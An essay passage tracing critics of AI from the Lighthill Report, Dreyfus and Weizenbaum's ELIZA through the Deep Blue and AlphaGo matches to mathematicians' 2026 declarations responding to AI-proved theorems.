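Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of the country's university science, wanted an outsider's view of AI, so it asked Sir James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluid flow, and he knew nothing about AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with replies by other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

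Lighthill sorted the research into three categories by purpose. Category A was advanced automation, such as programs to read print or work out the structure of chemicals. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called both "bridge" and "building robots", covered machines that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job or explaining the brain, such as programs that stacked blocks on a table. He found some respectable work in A and C, though less than people had hoped. He found general failure in B, and since B was supposed to hold the field together, he doubted that AI was one subject.

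Lighthill blamed much of the failure on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider. Papert's memo gives figures for two games. With about 30 legal moves in each chess position, looking six moves ahead produces 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Draughts, with about 7 moves in each position, produces only 117,649. Programmers coped by adding heuristics for choosing which lines to follow, but Lighthill replied that this knowledge came from people, so "the intelligence contribution is human". Even with such help, the best chess programs played like a good county club amateur.

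Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, answered in the same volume that B should stand for basic research, which aimed to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour and had already supplied most of the ideas and programming languages used in the other categories. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who had coined the name "artificial intelligence", agreed. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy), he wrote that Lighthill's scheme had no place for what was, or should have been, the field's main activity. Lighthill is hard to defend on this point, since a biologist can study how wings work in general without building an aeroplane or caring for a particular bird.

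McCarthy also criticized his own side. He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works. He called AI research "only moderately successful" so far. He had also bet £250 that chess programs would do much better by 1978, and he lost.

According to the overview printed with it, the report led the British academic establishment, including the council itself, to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Some work continued, but nobody attempted another major programme until September 1982. In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in which Lighthill called the general-purpose robot a mirage. His opponents were McCarthy, the psychologist Richard Gregory and Donald Michie of Edinburgh.

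Turing's explanation that intellectuals resist thinking machines because they fear for their livelihoods does not fit Lighthill. He was a professor of fluid dynamics whose job no program threatened, and the livelihoods at risk were those of the people building the machines. He may have felt some pride in the human species, since he hoped that growing respect for the human nervous system would calm the forecasters down. But he based his verdict on what programs had and had not done, and most of those facts were correct.

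### When programs learned from examples

Machines have since passed nearly all the specific limits these critics set. Lighthill thought that handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", that machines could learn to recognise many speakers only with a tiny vocabulary such as the ten digits, and that commercial translation programs had poor prospects. Phones now recognise handwriting, transcribe many speakers using large vocabularies, and translate text. According to Papert, Dreyfus had made fun of the idea that a computer could control a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. By 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm was beating every beginner it played. Computers have long been better at chess than any human, and AI systems now prove important new theorems, though both came decades later than Simon had predicted.

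Lighthill reduced his risk of being wrong by refusing to speculate beyond the end of the twentieth century. He reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge by then, and this proved right. He also expected AI to break up into separate parts, each succeeding by drawing on detailed knowledge of its own field. This forecast was less accurate, because general methods of learning from examples came to dominate speech, translation and games, often beating programs that specialists had spent years building their knowledge into.

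Dreyfus's case is harder to judge, because he ran two claims together. The first was that nobody would produce ordinary human understanding by writing down its rules. Researchers tried for decades, and he was largely right. A large language model can usually interpret an ambiguous sentence correctly, but no programmer gave it rules for doing so. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the model could predict text well. His second claim, that no digital computer could do such things, was wrong, since language models run on digital computers. At the lowest level they follow exact rules of arithmetic, but those rules don't specify how to understand a sentence.

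Dreyfus came close to seeing this difference in 1972, when he remarked that a computer could simulate a large net of randomly connected neurons, and that such a program would be "in no sense a heuristic program". In a later essay, he and his brother described two rival schools of AI, one that used logic to solve problems and one that imitated neurons and learned. The second school produced the language models. Papert was also only partly vindicated. He was right that much larger machines might do what small ones could not, but in 1969 he and his colleague Marvin Minsky published a book that discouraged research on simple neural networks.

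Dreyfus's supporters can argue that language models get their grasp of the world from text written by people with bodies. This may well explain how the models learned so much, but it does not show that they lack the abilities. Dreyfus could not easily have replied that the models behave intelligently without understanding anything, because in 1965 he set aside questions about whether robots were conscious and asked only what behaviour a digital computer could exhibit. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes a recent revival of his argument, in which people cite him as a prophet who suffered professionally for being right. He deserves credit for his criticism of rule-based programs, but not for the limit he set on what computers could do.

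### ELIZA and the people who confided in it

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to think, because of a program he had built, that people were too ready to see a mind in a machine. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described the program, which held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. When one user typed that men are all alike, ELIZA replied, "IN WHAT WAY?" When she said that her boyfriend had made her come there, it replied, "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE".

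Weizenbaum's program ELIZA did not understand the sentences typed to it. It scanned each one for keywords on a list, chose the highest-ranked one, and tried to fit the sentence to a template attached to that keyword. One template looked for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The sentence "It seems that you hate me" fits, so ELIZA dropped the opening, kept the word "hate", swapped the pronouns and put a stock phrase in front, which gave "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with any other word between "you" and "me". If it found no keyword, it typed an empty remark or returned to something the user had said earlier. After the single word "Bullies", it asked whether this had anything to do with the user's boyfriend, whom she had mentioned earlier.

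Weizenbaum had his program imitate a therapist because a therapist can seem wise while knowing almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum published the program's workings partly to make it seem less magical. He wrote that once people see how such a program works, they move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Turing had observed the same effect in 1948, but Weizenbaum hoped for it and thought his program deserved it.

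The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists the reactions to ELIZA that shocked its creator: people wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed that it had solved the problem of understanding language. By Weizenbaum's own account, his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In another version, which Seton Hill University reproduces, she was outraged to learn that he could read records of the conversations. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how many users reacted this way.

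ELIZA is a problem for anyone who, like Turing, would judge a mind by conversation, because its users thought it sympathized with them when it was only filling in templates. But they were not examining it, and ELIZA would have failed the first question that Turing's imaginary examiner asked the poet. Its success with users shows that feeling understood by a program is poor evidence that the program understands. ELIZA's lack of understanding does not show that language models lack it too, since they can answer questions like the examiner's.

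### Weizenbaum's case for refusal

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum, the inventor of ELIZA, wrote that he could see no way to set a bound on how intelligent a computer might become. He thought that its intelligence would always be alien to human intelligence in some matters, because a computer would not grow up and live among people as a person does. His main concern was with tasks that people should not give to computers, however capable the machines became. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) described the book as being about the immorality of using computers for work that only humans ought to do.

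Weizenbaum's leading example was psychotherapy. In a very hostile review of the book, "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy could not see why anyone would object to a program that cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost by it. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, much as some surgeons come to see everybody as something to cut and sew.

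McCarthy's question is a good one, and the reply only partly answers it. Researchers could ask patients whether a program makes them feel like objects. Weizenbaum said it necessarily would, but ELIZA's users seem to have felt listened to, which was what had alarmed him in the first place. His better argument was the wider one that machine therapy would change a culture's idea of what a human being is, and that this could do more harm than good even if individual patients got better. Making programs more capable does not refute that argument, and may make it more urgent, since many people now take their troubles to chatbots far more fluent than ELIZA.

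The book's criticism went beyond therapy. Weizenbaum said its main point, if it had only one, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough, whether from science, religion or computing. A year earlier, Weizenbaum (1975) had attacked Simon's suggestion that an ant is a simple system whose path looks complicated only because the ground is. He objected less to the simplification than to the habit of treating it as a complete account. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* gives another of his examples, about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative, without saying that the bombing was wrong.

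Weizenbaum also objected to research on speech recognition, which the US Defense Department was funding. He expected governments to use the technology to eavesdrop on people, and he cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was using computers to sort cable and telex messages leaving the country. He thought telephone calls were exempt only because computers could not yet follow speech. Computers can now do so, and progress in AI has therefore strengthened his objection, even though it has refuted much of what Dreyfus and Lighthill said about the limits of machines.

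Weizenbaum said McCarthy had misread him as claiming that computers could not be made to reason as powerfully as humans and that researchers should give up on any problem they had not solved in twenty years. Weizenbaum could quote passages from his book that contradicted both claims. Other readers, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, were milder. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Lederberg found both "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" in the book. In a message that September, Weizenbaum (1976) noted that Lederberg had revised his review, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments, and that McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his own.

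Neither of Turing's explanations fits Weizenbaum well. He earned his living from computers, and he did not think human worth depended on being cleverer than a machine, so he could readily admit that a machine might be very clever.

### Critics and builders explain each other

People on both sides kept offering psychological explanations for their opponents' positions. Turing had attributed the denial that machines could think to pride. Lighthill's explanation, the strangest of them, attributed the building of robots to envy. He repeated a theory that men do creative work to make up for being unable to give birth, and remarked that if it were true, building robots would be the ideal compensation. As evidence he noted that most robots lived in something like a child's world, where they played games, did puzzles and built towers of bricks. Lighthill called the theory highly uncertain, and his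 own report contains a simpler explanation for the robots' childlike surroundings, which is that computers of the time could not cope with anything more complicated than a table top.

Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have "nothing whatever to do with" the scientific value of the work. He was accusing Lighthill of the genetic fallacy, and the passage is open to that charge. But Lighthill also argued from the programs' record, and his verdict does not depend on the joke.

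Papert thought that readers praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions, and he sympathised with humanists who feared for "our traditional image of ourselves". This is almost the same as Turing's explanation that the resistance came from pride. But Papert also wrote that a taxi driver and his maiden Aunt Agatha held the same beliefs just as firmly, and that intellectuals merely had a technical vocabulary for expressing them. If he was right, intellectuals did not resist more than other people, which fits what Turing wrote in 1948 better than what he wrote in 1950. Papert was only giving an impression, though, and used Aunt Agatha as a debating device.

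McCarthy attributed Weizenbaum's book to "new left" politics and to a struggle over appointments at MIT. Weizenbaum called the second charge "bizarre and absurd", but in the same reply he twice described McCarthy as preoccupied with power. According to the blog post *The nerd is the enemy of civilisation*, the book also includes an unflattering portrait of MIT's young programmers, whose culture horrified Weizenbaum.

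In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck complained in *The Fifth Generation* that American intellectuals were not rushing to join the computer revolution. Most of them, they wrote, "live in a dream world, irresponsible and whimsical", and had no idea what was happening. Feigenbaum had a financial interest in AI, having helped to found two companies that sold AI software. The New York Review of Books asked Weizenbaum to review the book.

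## Chess and Go players after defeat by machines

Turing expected working machines to change some minds that argument could not. Chess and Go are good places to look for this effect because their results are indisputable, and in each game a machine publicly beat a champion whom many experts had expected to stay ahead for much longer.

### Why the games stood for intellect

Europeans had treated chess as a measure of the mind for centuries. A character in Goethe's play *Götz von Berlichingen* (1773) calls it a touchstone of the brain. In 1894 the French psychologist Alfred Binet published a study of how masters play blindfold chess. He later devised the school test that Americans turned into a scale of intelligence. AI researchers also saw chess as a measure of the mind. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to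 the core of human intellectual endeavor".

The Bolsheviks promoted chess among workers and soldiers as a tool of intellectual culture. The state later paid its best players, who held the world title without a break from 1948 to 1972. Mikhail Botvinnik, the first of these champions and also an electrical engineer, was proud of chess and spent much of his later life trying to write a program that would play like a master.

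Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than their opponent. Confucius thought the game merely better than idleness, but later Chinese scholars ranked it with the zither, calligraphy and painting as one of the four arts of a cultivated person. From the seventeenth century, Japan's shoguns paid stipends to four houses of Go players. In Korea, where people call the game baduk, crowds in Seoul greeted Cho Hun-hyun with a parade in 1989 after he won a major international tournament.

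Go was also much harder to program. A Go player often has more than 200 legal moves, several times as many as a chess player. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but nobody could write down how a Go master judges a half-finished board.

### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion and a former pupil of Botvinnik, described his 1996 match against IBM's computer Deep Blue as partly "a defense of the whole human race". He said that computers must not cross into human creativity. His remarks clearly express the pride Turing had in mind. Kasparov won that match 4–2 but lost the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½.

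Deep Blue, which could only play chess, examined about 200 million positions a second on specially built chips. It scored each position with a formula that engineers and grandmasters had tuned by hand, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force.

The second game upset Kasparov most. He expected the machine to take material, as computers usually did, but it made a quiet move that shut off his counterplay. He resigned, and analysts soon found that he could probably have forced a draw. Kasparov asked how a machine could play so subtly and then miss something so simple. He demanded the computer's records and hinted that a person had intervened, comparing the game to the goal Diego Maradona scored with his hand in the 1986 World Cup.

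Crediting a machine's best move to a hidden human is a form of denial, but Kasparov's suspicion had some basis. IBM's team could adjust the program between games and kept its work secret. IBM later published the records, which would help to settle the matter, but it refused a third match and retired the machine. Nobody has produced evidence of cheating. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov wrote that he used to answer "I don't know" when people asked whether Deep Blue had cheated, and that his answer was now no. By then he had long made peace with the machines, and in 1998 he had played a match in which both players consulted computers.

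Before Kasparov's rematch with Deep Blue, Newsweek put him on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand". Afterwards the columnist Charles Krauthammer titled his article on the result "Be Afraid". Academics disagreed about whether Deep Blue was thinking. The philosopher John Searle argued that it only manipulated symbols, which people then interpreted as chess moves. The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied to such arguments that denying Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Both men thought for a living, so their profession doesn't explain why they disagreed.

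The chess master David Levy is a clearer example of the effect Turing predicted. In 1978 he won his bet with McCarthy, in 1989 he lost all four games of a match against Deep Blue's predecessor, and he later wrote a book predicting that people would fall in love with robots.

### Lee Sedol against AlphaGo

A few months after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, but a computer did so nineteen years later.

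AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, used two neural networks. One suggested promising moves, having learned from games between strong human players and improved by playing against itself. The other estimated who was winning, although no programmer had specified what a good position looks like. AlphaGo then looked ahead along the suggested lines of play.

Lee Sedol of South Korea, who held 18 international titles, expected to beat AlphaGo easily, but in March 2016 he lost to it in Seoul by four games to one. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals thought sensible so early. Its network estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in ten thousand. One commentator thought it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. In the fourth game, Lee used his 78th move to wedge a stone between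 AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo had rated that move just as unlikely, and it replied badly and lost. Lee said he would not trade that win "for anything else in the world", Fortune (2016) reported.

After his third defeat, Lee told reporters that the defeat was his, not humanity's. Koreans spoke of an "AlphaGo shock". Within days President Park Geun-hye announced about a trillion won for AI research over five years, and said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI before it was too late. The Korea Baduk Association, which represents professional Go players, gave AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest rank. An Asia Economy column of December 2025 complained that the country had not made full use of the moment, so at least some Koreans remember the defeat mainly as a missed opportunity to build their own AI.

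Lee retired in November 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (TechYes, *Former Go champion beaten by DeepMind retires after declaring AI invincible*, 2019). AI may not have been his only reason, since he had also quarrelled with the professional players' association over its share of winnings. But he was still talking about the defeat in a 2024 interview, where he said that losing had meant, in a sense, "my entire world was collapsing" (quoted in The Decoder, *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*).

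Lee had the pride that Turing described, but he accepted that the machine was better and retired, without asking anyone to stop building such machines. Turing expected people in Lee's position to protect their rank by finding reasons to dismiss the machine. He seems not to have considered that they might lose interest in the rank.

Lee (2024) wrote in *8 years later*, an article for Google's blog, that the size of the game means AlphaGo "has to be creative, not just calculative". DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), also called move 37 creative in *From games to biology and beyond*. Hassabis sells AI and Lee was writing for the company that beat him, but Lee had said much the same in 2016, when he told a reporter that AlphaGo "made me question human creativity".

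### What professionals said in 2026

Ten years after the match, Lee spoke about AI at several public events, and his tone varied with the audience. In March 2026, at an event held by an AI company, he said that people had once competed against AI and were now starting to collaborate with it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports that he thought AI could make the game easier for beginners to learn. In April he appeared with Hassabis at a Google event. Asia Economy's *Lee Sedol* (2026) quotes him in its headline as having "realized how narrow my perspective was" after AlphaGo.

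In July Lee Sedol told a meeting of Korean business leaders that conviction, philosophy and narrative are "things only humans have". Turing had declined to give his radio listeners this kind of comfort. Lee also warned in the same speech that AI will make society more unequal, according to *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (Jo, 2026).

Lee was less cheerful about the game itself. He said that he had learned Go as an art, but that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes this remark and also covers the views of Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, who has studied with a program called KataGo for years and credits it with helping him reach first place. Shin Jin-seo calls that study almost an ascetic practice. He says in his autobiography, quoted in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro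 autobiographies #4*, that a truly brilliant move must go beyond the one the AI recommends. Lee learned Go before machines could play it well, while Shin Jin-seo was still a teenager when they overtook people. This may be why Lee mourns a change that Shin Jin-seo takes for granted.

### Training, cheating and pay

Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that nobody can now compete in professional Go without using AI. Programs have overturned centuries-old principles, and players try to copy the programs' moves even when they can't tell why those moves are good. Top players' openings have grown more alike. But anyone with a computer can now get advice that used to require a place in a strong study group, and more women have risen through the ranks as a result.

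*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Go professionals were playing better or merely copying AI. The researchers collected more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had the Go program KataGo choose a move, then compared the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the human's. Each human move was scored out of 100, losing one point for every percentage point by which its chance of winning fell below that of KataGo's move. A move with a 57% chance of winning therefore scored 97 if KataGo's had a 60% chance.

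The quality of Go players' moves had hardly changed for 66 years, but rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also made their first novel move, one that creates a sequence nobody had played before, earlier in the game. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points and novel moves by about 1.1. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were on average 0.6 percentage points worse than ordinary ones, and afterwards they were only about 0.1 worse.

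Some of this improvement could have come from memorising the machine's answers, so Shin and colleagues tested for that in several ways. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, and players can't be reciting known sequences at that stage, because 99% of games have left them all by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the machine's line. These are good tests, but the study can't rule out other causes, because there was no comparison group of professionals without AI after 2017. AI is still by far the most likely cause, because the change came suddenly after 66 flat years.

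Machines have improved chess and Go, but players now have to guard against opponents who use them to cheat. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted to using his phone in the toilet during a chess tournament, and the international federation banned him for six years. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association suspended Kim Eun-ji, a 13-year-old professional, for a year because she had used AI in an online game. When Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he suspected that a person had helped it.

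Banning AI during play is a kind of refusal, but it doesn't protect human pride in the way Turing described. Marathons ban bicycles, and nobody thinks the runners are hiding from the fact that bicycles are faster. Players could also have refused to study with AI, but professionals adopted it almost at once because those who refused would have lost.

The champions also kept their livelihoods. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, and Lee wrote that Go became more popular in Korea after his match. Spectators pay to see a person play under pressure, and a stronger machine doesn't provide that. Most intellectuals can't count on the same protection, because people who need a contract translated, for example, usually don't care whether the translator worked under pressure.

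### A champion wins with a head start

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one and won 250 million won and a car. He had a two-stone handicap, which gave him a starting lead of about 18 points, and five hours to think in each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse says that a similar program wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. Shin lost the first game after starting a fight, then won the other two by 4½ and 11½ points. He has said that nobody can beat AI on even terms.

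Newspapers still treated the result as a matter of human honour. Before the match, a headline in the Segye Ilbo, a Korean daily, called him humanity's "last pride". Afterwards, a headline in the same paper announced hope for "human intelligence" (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly called him the first human to defeat KataGo. An American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, had won 14 of 15 games against it in 2023 by using a weakness that another computer program had found, as Choi reported at the time in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. Pelrine slowly surrounded a large group of stones while distracting KataGo elsewhere, and it failed to detect the danger.

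Pelrine's games are better evidence of what machines lack than Shin Jin-seo's. An ordinary club player would have noticed the trap, so KataGo can outplay every professional and still miss something that seems basic to a person. But champions have blind spots too, and Morse's account of KataGo's strengths counts against the view that computers merely calculate. He thinks Shin read out sequences of moves better than the program did, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of several promising positions was best, a skill people used to call intuition.

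### The AI effect

The AI effect is people's habit of discounting an ability once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the best-known description of it. Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, reported it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

In the same book Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. He thought such a program might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. By 1996 he saw that he was wrong. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times, and explained that one can play chess without deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. His change of view is a good example of the AI effect, which he had described himself.

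The psychologists Santoro and Monin used the same name for a related effect, which they tested in five studies with 5,111 people, published in 2023. They first asked people how capable humans and AI were of 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share some of these, such as using logic and language, while others, such as personality, morality and relationships, seemed distinctively human. In the main experiment, as Stanford GSB describes it, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did.

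This is the best evidence that news of machines changes what people say matters about being human, though the experiments measured opinions just after people read one article, and the effect may fade. It is weaker evidence for Turing's account of pride, because a reader who decides that kindness matters more than logic has not denied that machines can reason. That reader may find the subject less threatening, having stopped tying human worth to winning at chess. Turing thought intellectuals would find this harder than others would, but these experiments were not designed to test that. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will keep finding new distinctions or get used to having a lot in common with machines.

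### When it is fair to move the line

A teacher who sets an essay to check whether pupils have read a novel will set something else once she learns that they can pass by reading a summary. That is fair, because the essay was a poor test of what she wanted to know. But if she lets most of the class keep their marks and changes the rules only for a boy she dislikes, or won't say what would satisfy her, the boy has reason to complain.

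Hofstadter's change of mind about chess was fair. He had valued chess as a sign of general intelligence, and Deep Blue played it superbly without having any. He also openly admitted that he had been wrong, which people who change their criteria for intelligence often don't do. It's still reasonable to consider Kasparov intelligent because of his chess, since he can't examine 200 million positions a second and must choose his moves some other way.

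Go is a harder case for the deniers. Someone who said in 1997 that Go would resist computers because it needs judgment can't dismiss AlphaGo as a fast calculator, because the program did learn to judge. They also can't say, as Weizenbaum said of ELIZA, that the magic disappears once one sees how the program works, since professionals still find many of KataGo's moves mysterious. They can fairly say that skill at Go does not require a general understanding of the world. But if they now say that Go never needed judgment, they are changing their standard only because a machine has met it.

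Hofstadter then faced the question again with language. In 2022 he published an article in The Economist about nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to the language model GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. He reasonably concluded that the model was clueless about its own cluelessness. A year later, after seeing newer models, he said in an interview that their progress had upset some of his deepest beliefs. He said he found it humbling, felt inferior, and thought about it nearly every day. But that summer he still criticised a model's imitation of his prose as hollow.

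Few people had more pride at stake than Hofstadter. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, he had said years earlier that if a small chip could trivialise the minds of great artists, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about". His pride made the progress of language models painful to him, but he still admitted that they had progressed.

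## Mathematicians' declarations on AI in 2026

Hofstadter's distress about language models spread among mathematicians in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) described their grief and anger, and quoted one who warned that "if we don't adapt, there's just no more math in 50 years". In 1947 Turing had expected the "masters", who were also mathematicians, to protect their jobs with gibberish. By 2026 AI could prove new theorems, the work that mathematicians prize most, and they responded with two public declarations.

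### What AI had proved by each date

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, in the long run, the largest possible number grows more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power of n above 1. The model showed that some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. Will Sawin of Princeton soon improved the result and worked out an explicit exponent, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Many mathematicians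 thought OpenAI's result was good enough for the top journals.

On 8 September OpenAI solved one of the Clay Institute's problems. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must always stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that the hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer irregularly as numbers get larger. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann found that their pattern depends on the behaviour of a certain function.

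Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a group of independent mathematicians reported the next day that several checking programs had accepted every step. But nobody could read the proof in any ordinary sense. Alpöge's attempt at a version for people ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

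When mathematicians published their first declaration in June, AI had produced one celebrated research result. By the second declaration, in September, it had solved a problem with a million-dollar prize. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed ten weeks later.

### The Leiden Declaration

The first text, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 2 June. It grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden, the Netherlands, where about 60 people from ten countries discussed the mechanization of mathematics. They included mathematicians, philosophers, historians and computer scientists. Sixteen of them, led by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, spent the next eight months working on the declaration.

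The group listed five values of mathematical research and a threat to each.

| What mathematicians value | What threatens it |
|---|---|
| A proof gives certainty and shows why a result is true | AI can produce plausible arguments that are wrong and hard to tell from real proofs |
| Named authors take credit for a result and answer for its correctness | Models draw on published work without citing it properly, and developers have used some of that work without permission |
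| Anyone with the expertise can check an argument, without private knowledge or equipment | Hiring and funding may come to favour people who use AI over those who lack access to it or object to the companies |
| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before others can examine them |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions, and gain understanding and judgment from pursuing them | Companies may steer research towards questions that suit machines, and understanding may be lost |

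The group said that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to "automated systems". They asked mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to consider whether to use it at all. They asked governments to regulate the industry and to pay for public computing power, so that researchers would depend less on private companies.

The International Mathematical Union, the field's world body, endorsed the declaration. Its vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that mathematics should always remain "a profoundly human endeavour". More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed by 11 June, according to *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026). A later count was 2,616. Harris, a Columbia University professor, was one of the declaration's sixteen drafters.

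Outsiders can check most of these complaints. In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Portegies pointed out that Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its program had solved three hard competition problems, then took more than a year to publish its methods in a journal. Editors were receiving more AI-written proofs than they could vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, thought AI could be extremely useful, but that its usefulness was becoming small "compared to the huge mess around it". The Riemann proof later showed that Lean can settle whether a very long argument is correct. The group had partly anticipated this, warning that people could still make mistakes when translating between the computer's version of an idea and their own.

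The group's advice to governments has held up less well. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", it warned that technology companies had a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products could do. That was true, but within six months AI had solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics.

The group objected to companies using success in mathematics as a measure of general reasoning, but did not deny that machines could prove theorems. The history of chess gives some support to their caution, since Deep Blue could only play chess. The comparison is weaker for mathematics, because the systems that proved theorems in 2026 were large language models of a kind that could also write essays and computer programs.

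### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published their own declaration on 11 September, three days after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Terence Tao, who won the medal in 2006, introduced it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). He explained that it had come out of a week of discussions, and regretted that the medallists had not had time to consult as widely as the Leiden group. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed it.

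The medallists began with a much plainer concession than any in the June text, writing that language models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They also wrote of "AI-conceived ideas", whereas Jefferson had told BBC listeners in 1952 that man was the one with the ideas.

They objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed the idea, simplified it and connected it with what they already knew, until a textbook could explain it to students. A solution was therefore a good sign that understanding had grown. If a machine supplies the solution and nobody does the rest of this work, the sign is no longer reliable, because mathematicians may get better results without understanding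 more.

The medallists also feared that a flood of results "could destroy fertile ground". Teachers often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and a machine may now solve those problems first. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) reported that language models could produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no help. The danger to students seems real, though teachers can still forbid them to use the machine.

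Both declarations raise concerns about credit, haste and the danger of losing understanding. The Leiden group made detailed recommendations to mathematicians, their organisations, governments and companies, while the medallists recommended almost nothing specific. The medallists said that the companies' goals were "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians, but that AI could also help genuine study, and that whether it did would depend largely on the people in control of it.

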